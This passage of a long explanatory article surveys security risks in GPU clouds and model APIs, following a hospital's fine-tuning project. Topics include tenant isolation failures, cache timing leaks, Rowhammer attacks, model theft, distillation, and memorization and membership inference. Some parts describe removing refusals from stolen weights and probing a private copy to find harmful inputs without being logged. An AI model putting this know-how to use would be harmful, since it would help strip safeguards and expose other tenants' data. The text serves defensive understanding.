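A third provider's monitoring system exposed data about other tenants. The testers' dashboard showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, the size of its folders, the names of its projects and how many requests its models were answering.

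All this is metadata, or information about the work. Nanos and colleagues do not describe seeing any weights, training examples or prompts through the InfiniBand network or the monitoring key. Metadata still helps an intruder choose a target. A project name might reveal that a hospital is training on cancer records, and a list of machines shows where to look for them. Logs may also contain more than their owners intend, so a key that gives access to all of them is dangerous even if the logs the testers opened were harmless.

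#### Code on another tenant's machine

The most serious finding involved vCluster, a program that divides one Kubernetes cluster into what look like separate clusters. Its documentation recommends giving each tenant its own machines, but the provider had tenants share them. Software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, network rules did not block traffic between tenants, and the program that controls containers on each machine was reachable from the internet. Each mistake alone might not have been disastrous, but together they gave the testers three possible ways to run code on another tenant's machines, and the testers got one of them working in an afternoon.

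The provider set up a second tenant for SemiAnalysis to attack, so the test didn't touch a real customer. The testers ran their code on that tenant, which demonstrated access to everything a tenant processes, including models and data. The provider took months to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its documentation.

One real tenant on the cluster sold answers from open models to the public, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. An attacker on the cluster could have read the prompts from this tenant's users and perhaps changed the answers. Coding agents often run commands they receive from a model, so a changed answer could have caused an agent to run an attacker's program on a user's computer. The article also lists reading other tenants' data on inference endpoints among its results, but does not explain whose data the testers read or how much.

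#### How far to trust the audit

SemiAnalysis does not name the providers with these faults or say how many had each one, so outsiders cannot check the findings or use them to estimate how common such faults are. It does name Azure for a much smaller problem, running an outdated NVIDIA driver in an environment the testers used. SemiAnalysis reports that every provider either confirmed a repair in writing or had one that the testers verified.

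SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which published the full ratings a few weeks after the security findings, refers to market models that SemiAnalysis sells and includes advertisements for consulting staff. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) stated that clients' payments had no connection with the ratings. That claim gets a little support from SemiAnalysis's refusal when a provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften a sentence about machines visible on the provider's network. The finding about those machines came from a test in November 2025, before the main round.

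The 25 providers are about 8% of the 323 that SemiAnalysis tracks. They had a reason to prepare, because they had lent their clusters to a firm that was going to rate them. I don't expect providers that avoided the test to do better.

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, reached a similar view after assessing several leading GPU clouds as a customer. Wendell trusted only one with customers' work and wrote that some "top" providers "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, identifies Nebius, which Databricks uses, as the apparent exception. Wendell's account is a second opinion, with no technical details or further cases.

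Large clouds have had failures of this kind too. Wiz's *Off Guard* mentions a chain of flaws in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, that gave full read and write access to every database on the service.

### Whether AI is making old flaws more dangerous

The testers used AI models to help build their demonstrations, but SemiAnalysis mostly did not find the surge in newly reported flaws that it had expected AI to cause. Quarterly counts for NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, a popular container program, showed no clear jump. The Linux kernel's count was heading for a record in August 2026, but June was ordinary and the overall change was not statistically significant. Counts did rise for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software and for companies in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to find flaws in widely used software. Nanos and colleagues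 thought heavier use could explain the increase for the AI software, and that Glasswing's members had a reason to publicise their repairs.

Newer figures, however, show published flaws across all software rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data reported in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. By 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues were themselves writing about rising counts in *Cybersecurity Monday* (2026). The August result may still be right for the few programs it covered, but it no longer reflects the general trend.

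For a tenant, how quickly a provider fixes flaws matters more than how many there are. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that vendors had already fixed. Its analysts think attackers may be using AI to identify the flaws from the fixes. Most of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tested updated their software monthly or less often, which leaves servers vulnerable for weeks after attackers can start studying a fix. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers join NVIDIA's programme for early notice of flaws and automate their updates. They knew of only one GPU cloud, Together, that paid outsiders to report flaws.

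### Answers sent to the wrong customer

Separation can also fail without an attacker. On 23 September 2025 Google discovered that Vertex AI had been sending some models' answers to the wrong recipients. Some requests carried a header that asks the server to confirm before the sender transmits the rest of the request. Certain proxies, the programs that pass requests and answers between customers and models, mishandled this header and lost track of which answer belonged to which request. For example, if three requests used the same connection, the second sender could receive the answer to the first request and the third sender the answer to the second.

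The fault affected streaming requests, in which the answer arrives piece by piece. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), it involved Anthropic's Claude and models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and AI21, as well as some models that customers had deployed themselves. Google's Gemini models were unaffected. Google had fixed the service for Claude by 26 September and for the other affected models by 28 September, and added tests and alerts to catch a recurrence. It rated the fault medium severity and described the number of misdirected answers as limited, without giving a figure or saying when the fault began.

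Even one misdirected answer can matter to a hospital, because a summary of a patient's history repeats much of what the clinician typed. Here, that summary could have appeared on a stranger's screen, and the clinician might have received someone else's text instead. Searching the logs for intruders would not have revealed the problem, because everyone involved had permission to use the service. Customers with dedicated or private endpoints, which do not share that path with others, were not affected.

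### Dedicated machines and what the last tenant leaves behind

A customer who does not want to share a machine can rent bare metal, a whole physical server without the provider's virtualisation layer. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI developers rent GPU clusters this way, treat the provider's systems as untrusted and generally give the provider's staff only read access.

| | Shared server | Dedicated server |
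|---|---|---|
| Escape from a container | Can reach the neighbours' work | Reaches only the same customer's work |
| Fault in shared control software, storage or monitoring | Exposes the tenant | Still exposes the tenant if the provider shares them |
| Rights over the machine | Usually limited | Usually full administrator rights |
| Firmware changed by an earlier tenant | Harder for a tenant to do | Possible unless the provider prevents or removes it |
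| GPUs the hospital pays for | One | Eight |

Dedicated servers still need a network, and a misconfigured network made the 532 hostnames visible. Separate hardware also would not have prevented ModeLeak, which used an altered model to steal from the same customer's other models.

Bare metal also gives tenants control over software that can remain on the server after they leave. Between customers, the provider normally erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system. This does not remove firmware, the software built into a device, because it is stored on the device itself. An important case is NVIDIA's BlueField network card, which has its own processor, memory and operating system. Many GPU clouds use it to control which parts of the network each tenant can reach.

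In its default mode, the card trusts the server's administrator, who can reinstall the card's software. This is sensible in a company's own data centre, but on rented bare metal the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to confine. A hostile tenant could loosen the network rules or leave altered software on the card. The next customer's server would be freshly installed, but the card could still watch or redirect its traffic.

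SemiAnalysis checked for the connection between server and card at a handful of providers and found it open on at least one machine. It did not report altering a card or finding one that someone else had altered, so the exposure has no known victim. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks the server's administrator from accessing the card. SemiAnalysis recommends that providers restrict access to the card, reinstall its software and firmware between tenants, and keep tenants off the separate management network used to control the servers.

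For an occasional fine-tuning job, the hospital could reasonably rent a virtual machine with a GPU to itself. This costs much less than renting eight GPUs and puts a second barrier around the container. Before uploading notes, the hospital should ask whether other tenants share its cluster control software and storage network. If it rents bare metal, it should also ask what the provider reinstalls between customers, because wiping the disks does not remove anything a previous customer left on the network card.

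## Leaks through shared chips, memory and caches

Tenants who share equipment can learn about each other's work without breaking any access rule, for example from how quickly a server replies or what a program leaves behind in a chip's memory. Security engineers call such a leak a side channel because the information escapes through a by-product of the computation. A tenant can also change a neighbour's data by reading its own memory so often that bits in nearby memory flip.

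| Mechanism | What researchers obtained | Where the attacker has to be | Tests on commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data left in GPU memory | A model's answers and fragments of its weights | On the same GPU | None |
| Shared prompt caches | Whether someone had recently sent a given text, and one fact about a model's architecture | Anywhere, with an account at the same service | Yes, between the researchers' own accounts |
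| Size and rhythm of encrypted traffic | The topic of a prompt | On the network between user and service | Yes, with the researchers' own prompts |
| Bit flips | A ruined model, and later full access to a GPU's memory | On the same GPU, or possibly in a container on the same server | On rented GPUs, but never against another customer |

None of these experiments recovered training data, but full access to a GPU's memory would expose any training examples it held at the time.

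### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU contains many small processing units, each with a little fast memory that programs use as scratch space. When one program finishes, the next gets the same space. If nothing clears it in between, the new program can read what the old one wrote there.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found this fault in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. They had one program fill the scratch memory with a known number and another program look for it. They tested 11 devices, and the affected ones included an iPhone 12 Pro, a MacBook Air with an M2 chip, two Android phones with Qualcomm chips and AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT desktop card. Google also found the fault in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI in clouds, and Arm both confirmed that their devices were unaffected. Tests on Intel's hardware did not find the fault.

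The AMD card has 84 processing units with 64 KB of scratch memory each, so an attacker could collect

84 × 64 KB ≈ 5.5 MB

each time the victim's program gave up the GPU. A language model runs many short GPU programs to answer one question. With a model of 7 billion weights, the total came to 181 MB per query.

The attacker could identify which public model the victim was running from about 80 MB of its weights, and then download that model. The input to the model's last layer took up only 4 KB, so it fitted entirely in the scratch memory. By combining the stolen input with the downloaded weights, the attacker could reconstruct the answer word by word, with occasional gaps and mistakes. For the demonstration, the researchers had replaced one calculation in the victim's software with a more typical version of their own.

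The attack therefore exposes conversations with a public model, but it captures too little to copy a private one. On an affected GPU, it could also expose conversations with the hospital's model, because anyone can download Llama's last layer and the hospital's adapter leaves that layer unchanged.

Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak between containers on shared Linux servers but did not demonstrate it on a commercial cloud. They had no conclusive evidence either way about large clouds, but thought them unlikely to be exposed because large providers rarely let two customers share a GPU and tend to divide its memory physically when they do.

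The fix is to clear the scratch memory before another program can start. One AMD driver cleared it in a separate step, so an attacker's program could run first. Clearing the memory slows processing somewhat, though the researchers didn't say by how much. NVIDIA and Intel already appeared to clear it. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, Qualcomm and Imagination had released updates, and AMD was still working on a fix.

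### Response times and shared prompt caches

Before a language model writes a response, it processes the prompt. For each token it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. In most chat models these results depend only on the token itself and those before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 2,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens, even if they end differently. A server can save these results in a prompt cache and reuse them, so it doesn't have to process the hospital's standard instructions again for every patient, for example.

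A service starts replying sooner when it can reuse cached results. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent text with the same beginning. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, and the service itself directs the request to a server that may hold the victim's results.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts.

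#### Telling two sets of timings apart

Network delays and busy servers make reply times vary, so a few fast replies prove little. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of replies that arrive within time *t*. The test finds the largest gap between the two groups:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_repeated(*t*) − *F*_new(*t*)]

If there is no caching, a gap of at least *D* arises by chance with a probability of roughly

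*p* ≈ e^(−*nD*²)

where *n* is the number of timings in each group.

The published data include 25 consecutive requests with the same prompt to one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds, and the other 19 took 76 to 280. The service probably spread the requests over several servers with separate caches, so only some requests reached a server that had saved the result.

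Suppose that replies to new prompts vary in the same way as those 19 slow ones. Within 60 milliseconds, 6 of the 25 repeated requests have come back, or 24%, but none of the new ones have, so *D* = 0.24. With 25 timings in each group,

*p* ≈ e^(−25 × 0.24²) = e^(−1.44) ≈ 0.24

Chance would produce such a gap about one time in four. With 250 timings in each group, the probability of the same gap arising by chance falls to e^(−14.4), or about 6 in 10 million. Even that would have missed the audit's threshold of *p* below 1 in 100 million, which corresponds to a gap of at least 0.27. When one request from the first account was not enough to reveal caching, the researchers sent 5 and then 25, which would put the prompt into more servers' caches.

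#### What the audit found

The test detected caching at eight providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only the embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, so these results describe the services as they were then.

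A negative result was less informative because the test could miss caching. DeepSeek reported cache use in its replies, but the test could not detect it from the timings.

An attacker also has a harder task than an auditor, who can repeat the experiment with hundreds of new prompts. An attacker checking for one particular text gets only one clean attempt, because that attempt puts the text in the cache. A fast reply is good evidence that the text was already cached, but a slow one may just mean that the request went to a different server.

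Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct anyone's prompt word by word, because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Detection also became less accurate for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. They suggest known templates might be easier targets. An attacker who knew the hospital's standard form could try patients' names in the blank, but a name adds only a few tokens, a difference too small to measure in the audit.

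Timing showed that OpenAI's embedding model reused work between prompts with the same beginning but different endings. This is possible only if the model processes each token without using later ones, a design choice OpenAI had not disclosed. The timing did not reveal any of the model's weights.

Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. This should slow replies only slightly, since different customers seldom send the same long text, although the audit did not measure this. A provider could instead delay fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. The provider would still save computing time, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

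### The size and rhythm of encrypted traffic

Zhou and colleagues group attackers who time a shared cache with those who watch encrypted traffic, since neither can see the content itself. An internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi network can record the encrypted messages between a user and a model without having an account.

The encryption used on the web hides what a message says but not how long it is:

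size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. A three-letter token makes a slightly shorter message than a seven-letter one. Each answer therefore produces a pattern of message sizes and pauses, and answers on the same topic tend to have similar patterns.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether such patterns reveal the topic of a prompt. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially available models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and pauses. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

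For 17 of the models, the best classifier could identify at least a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm. The researchers project from this that an observer could find one such conversation among 10,000 others, and that every conversation flagged would be about money laundering.

The data are too thin for that conclusion. Even if a classifier had checked all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 11,716, by the usual 95% bound. That allows up to 2.6 false alarms among 10,000 conversations. If the classifier catches a fifth of the real ones, precision could be as low as

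0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 2.6) ≈ 7%

McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection. They also tested only one topic, with one question per conversation. The attack might be more accurate for an observer who has more recordings, or several conversations from the same person. More varied traffic on a real network might make it less accurate.

The study demonstrated the leak on live commercial services, although it used the researchers' own prompts. The leak exposes the topic of a conversation but not the text, the weights or the training data. For a hospital that sends notes to an inference API, the topic alone can be sensitive, especially if an observer can connect the traffic to one clinic or one patient's appointment.

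#### Three partial fixes

A provider can add random characters to each message, group several tokens together, or insert dummy messages. The effect was measured by average precision, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

| Fix | Average precision before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
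| Dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These figures come from GPT-4o mini, on which the fixes worked less well than on most models. Grouping worked much better on several others. The team tested padding on Microsoft's live service but simulated the other two fixes on recorded traffic. Limited live testing is a common weakness in the field. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services at less than half the rate for attacks.

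OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. All the main results predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk with current methods.

Customers can partly protect themselves by turning streaming off, so that an observer can see little more than the answer's total length and the time it took. A clinician would then have to wait for the complete answer, but the delay wouldn't matter for an overnight job that summarises notes.

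### Bit flips from repeated memory access

Most GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. The memory refreshes all its charges many times a second, but a program that reads one row thousands of times between refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

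*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. The University of Toronto team flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, after about 30 hours of testing on each section.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format represents a weight as

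± (1 + *m*/1024) × 2^(*e* − 15)

where *e* is a five-bit exponent. Its highest bit is worth 16, so changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the others. When the team did this to ResNet50, an image-recognition model, its accuracy fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Four other image models failed just as badly. Two of the four flips that the team tried on them hit this bit, while the other two hit less important bits and made almost no difference.

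For this attack, the victim and the attacker had to take turns on the same GPU with error correction switched off. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory immediately, so that the attacker could get the model's weights placed in memory vulnerable to bit flips. The team ran the attack on its own workstation. They found no bit flips on a data-centre A100 GPU rented in a cloud or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

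#### From damaged weights to stolen memory

GPUHammer could damage a model but not read it. *GPUBreach* (2026) targets page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. An attacker who flips a bit in a page table on an A6000 can gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, including any prompts, weights and training examples stored there. The attack still assumes that error correction is off.

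Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, made the bit flips far more common. Their attack produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000, up from about 16 with the original attack. On three related cards rented from a cloud provider, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte. Taking control of the GPU's memory took about a minute on all four cards, compared with almost 22 hours for the original method on the A6000.

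That many bit flips can also defeat error-correcting memory, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence. This memory stores extra bits with each 16-byte block of data to detect and repair errors.

| Flipped bits in one block | What error correction does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs it | Work continues normally |
| Two | Detects the error but cannot repair it | The GPU stops after about 10 milliseconds and needs a reset |
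| Three | May mistake it for a single error and change the wrong bit | Work continues with false data |

With error correction on, the team caused 94 two-bit errors and one three-bit error on its A6000. Errors at this rate would crash the GPU about once an hour, and the team estimates that a cloud would lose more than five hours of service a day from that machine. The team also used both kinds of error to gain administrator rights on the host computer. The two-bit method had to finish within the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped, and it worked only with a common hardware protection for the computer's main memory switched off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

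#### What this means for a cloud

The researchers have not taken another customer's data from a commercial cloud. They worked inside their own virtual machines on the rented cards. The cloud kept error correction off and customers could not turn it on, so the researchers ran every test against error correction on their own A6000.

A customer with a whole GPU and its own virtual machine shares none of that GPU's memory with other tenants, so neighbours cannot attack each other through it. The danger is greater where each tenant has a GPU but only containers separate the tenants. An attacker who gained administrator rights on the host could then expose every tenant on the server, though nobody has demonstrated this on a commercial service.

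Lin and colleagues also found no bit flips on the NVIDIA A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30 cards they rented. The chips may be safe from Rowhammer, or the attack may just need a different pattern of memory access to work on them. The team did not report tests on the H100, which many companies use to train and run large models.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's security notice to 21 August 2026 and gives 15 November as the release date for the exploit code. Providers should therefore assume that attackers have the code. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, warned its members in August and noted that GPUThor had no CVE number, so many security tools will miss vulnerable cards.

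Error correction is still worth turning on, because it increases the time needed to prepare an attack on the A6000 from about a minute to several days. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. An A6000 would still have roughly 45 of its 48 GB available, enough for the 35 GB of weights in the hospital's compressed model. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

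Keeping tenants out of each other's memory protects better against data tampering. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each tenant a physically separate part of the memory. Confidential computing processes data in hardware-protected memory and assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, though it has weaknesses against someone with physical access to the server. Lin and colleagues concluded that either arrangement would have blocked their attack on another tenant's model.

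## What a copied model is worth and what it reveals about its training data

Anyone who copies a model's weights, whether from a bucket, a registry or a GPU's memory, can run the model, retrain it and study it in private. The weights also retain traces of the training data, so an intruder may learn something about the patients from the hospital's adapter without ever opening the bucket of patient notes.

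### Running, changing and studying a stolen model

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, enough GPU memory, and a few small files that describe the architecture and the token vocabulary. These files are usually in the same folder as the weights. The hospital's compressed model fits on one 80 GB GPU, and free software will run it. The thief pays no per-token fees, and no provider logs the prompts. The owner cannot switch off the copy the way it could cancel a stolen access key. However, the thief doesn't get the owner's later improvements, and needs many GPUs to serve the copy to many users.

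Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters. A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the filters, which run on the provider's servers, and can remove the refusals through further training because they are in the weights. Zhou and colleagues include attacks that do this through providers' own fine-tuning services, where the provider can at least inspect the uploaded examples. The thief can train in private and try as often as necessary.

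Having a copy of the model also makes it easier to find inputs that it handles badly. An outsider who queries a service sees only its answers, but an attacker with the weights can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would change the output, and use that to search for harmful inputs. Because the attacker tests these inputs on the copy, rate limits don't apply and the provider has no record of failed attempts. The attacker then sends the live service only the inputs that worked, as Microsoft's red team did in its exercise. An attacker targeting the hospital might look for wording in a note that makes the model leave an allergy out of its summary.

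The value of a copied model depends on what the thief could have obtained without it. A private model with 70 billion weights may have been very expensive to train. An adapter for a public model, like the ones ModeLeak exposed, mainly saves a rival the work of collecting and labelling data, and a rival with its own notes could train one fairly cheaply.

### Copying a model through its interface

In model extraction, an attacker with an ordinary account can copy a model without a breach by sending it many queries and using the answers to build what Zhao and colleagues call a substitute model. They measure the substitute's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the target.

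In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that some simple models give up their exact weights this way. Logistic regression, a common method for medical risk scores, turns a list of *d* measurements *x* into a probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of *d* weights and *b* is a constant. Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

so each answer supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for everything. A score based on 20 measurements would take 21 queries. The attack needs precise probabilities, so a service that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" is harder to copy.

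In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial language models. This layer turns a list of *h* numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. The researchers collected enough scores to count those directions and reconstruct the layer in a mathematically equivalent form. Doing this for two small, older OpenAI models cost less than $20. The other layers remained secret, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

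#### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Most copying through an interface now targets a model's abilities rather than its weights. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. It also accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so per-account limits would have done little to stop the copying.

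In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used ordinary interfaces, third-party clouds, intermediaries that hide user details, and a grey market of proxies called transfer stations, and their software allegedly switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

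The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. Token counts cannot establish that, because they don't measure how good the models would have been without the copied answers. Some of the advisory's dates are also doubtful. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out after that period, and DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of its models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

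The agencies advise developers to share information and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could harm an innocent customer. For example, a hospital that opens an account and sends a year of notes overnight looks much like a distiller, and a subtly wrong summary is worse for a clinician than a refusal.

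Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. A company can count only the harvesting it detects, so the real reduction may be smaller. Martindale adds that distillers can buy other people's conversations, which is harder to stop. An intermediary's archive, such as the chat logs that 302.ai left open, contains prompts and answers in the form a distiller needs.

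A distilled copy resembles the original mainly on the kinds of tasks that the collected answers cover. It doesn't automatically come with the original's safeguards, and Anthropic objects that developers have released such models without adding comparably strong safeguards.

### Passages a model can reproduce

Memorization means that a model's weights encode specific passages from its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured both with passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 word for word:

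*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. Even if every factor is 90%, *p* is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if *p* was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. Someone who has the weights can calculate *p* in a single pass, without generating any text.

They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. In a random sample from the whole collection, Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 0.6% of the passages, but the share varied greatly between books. For each of two books, the table gives the share of the text that lies within passages a model completes with at least the stated probability.

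| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and got it to output nearly the whole book. As a check, they ran the passage test on four books published after the Llama models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

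Counting only exact matches understates how much training data a model leaks, because a patient's note with a misplaced comma still reveals the diagnosis. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a 50-token continuation as a match if it had no more than five token changes. By this measure, OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, could complete at least 2.57% of a sample of Wikipedia passages, compared with 1.42% for exact matches. The usual test, which checks only one continuation built from the model's most likely next tokens, found 0.61%. Larger models also leaked more. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to 4,324 in the one with 70 billion.

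#### Predictable text and impractical extraction

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the wording is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar ones written later. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Predictability therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Clinical notes are full of stock phrases, so an auditor who tested the hospital's model with short passages would probably get many false alarms.

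The researchers also distinguished what a model has memorized from what someone could realistically extract. They concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author for comparison. But only 12.3% was in passages that 100,000 attempts would almost certainly reproduce word for word. Some of the other memorized passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹ of being reproduced on any given attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, producing one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

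These rates are a poor guide to how much of a patient's note a thief could recover. Famous books appear online many times, whereas a patient's note may appear in the training set only once. But fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset several times, and the hospital's standard form would give a thief the opening words to use as a prompt.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

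A thief who already has a record, or can guess its contents, can use membership inference to try to find out whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even if the record itself contains nothing new. All the patients in the Dana-Farber study had breast cancer, so showing that someone's note was in the training set would reveal the diagnosis.

Models usually predict their training examples slightly better than other text. The size of a model's prediction error is called its loss, so a low loss on a record is a hint that the record was in the training data. It is only a hint, because some text is easy to predict anyway. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for this in four steps:

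1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker measures the record's loss under each reference model.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to the losses in each group.
4. The attacker compares how well the two curves explain the target model's loss:

Λ = P(loss | trained with the record) / P(loss | trained without it)

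Suppose that the losses average 2.0 with the record and 2.4 without it, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.1, then

Λ = e^(−0.1² / (2 × 0.2²)) / e^(−0.3² / (2 × 0.2²)) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) ≈ 2.7

The observed loss is 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. A careful attacker would want a much higher ratio before concluding that the model was trained on that record.

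#### Why rare members are hard to identify

How far to trust a positive result depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Let π be that share, *T* the share of members that the test detects and *F* the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged record really is a member is

π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

A test might detect 10% of members and wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, a positive result is right about 99% of the time, but if only 1% are members, that falls to about 50%. For example, with 157 members among 15,700 patients, the test would correctly flag about 16 people and wrongly flag about 16 others.

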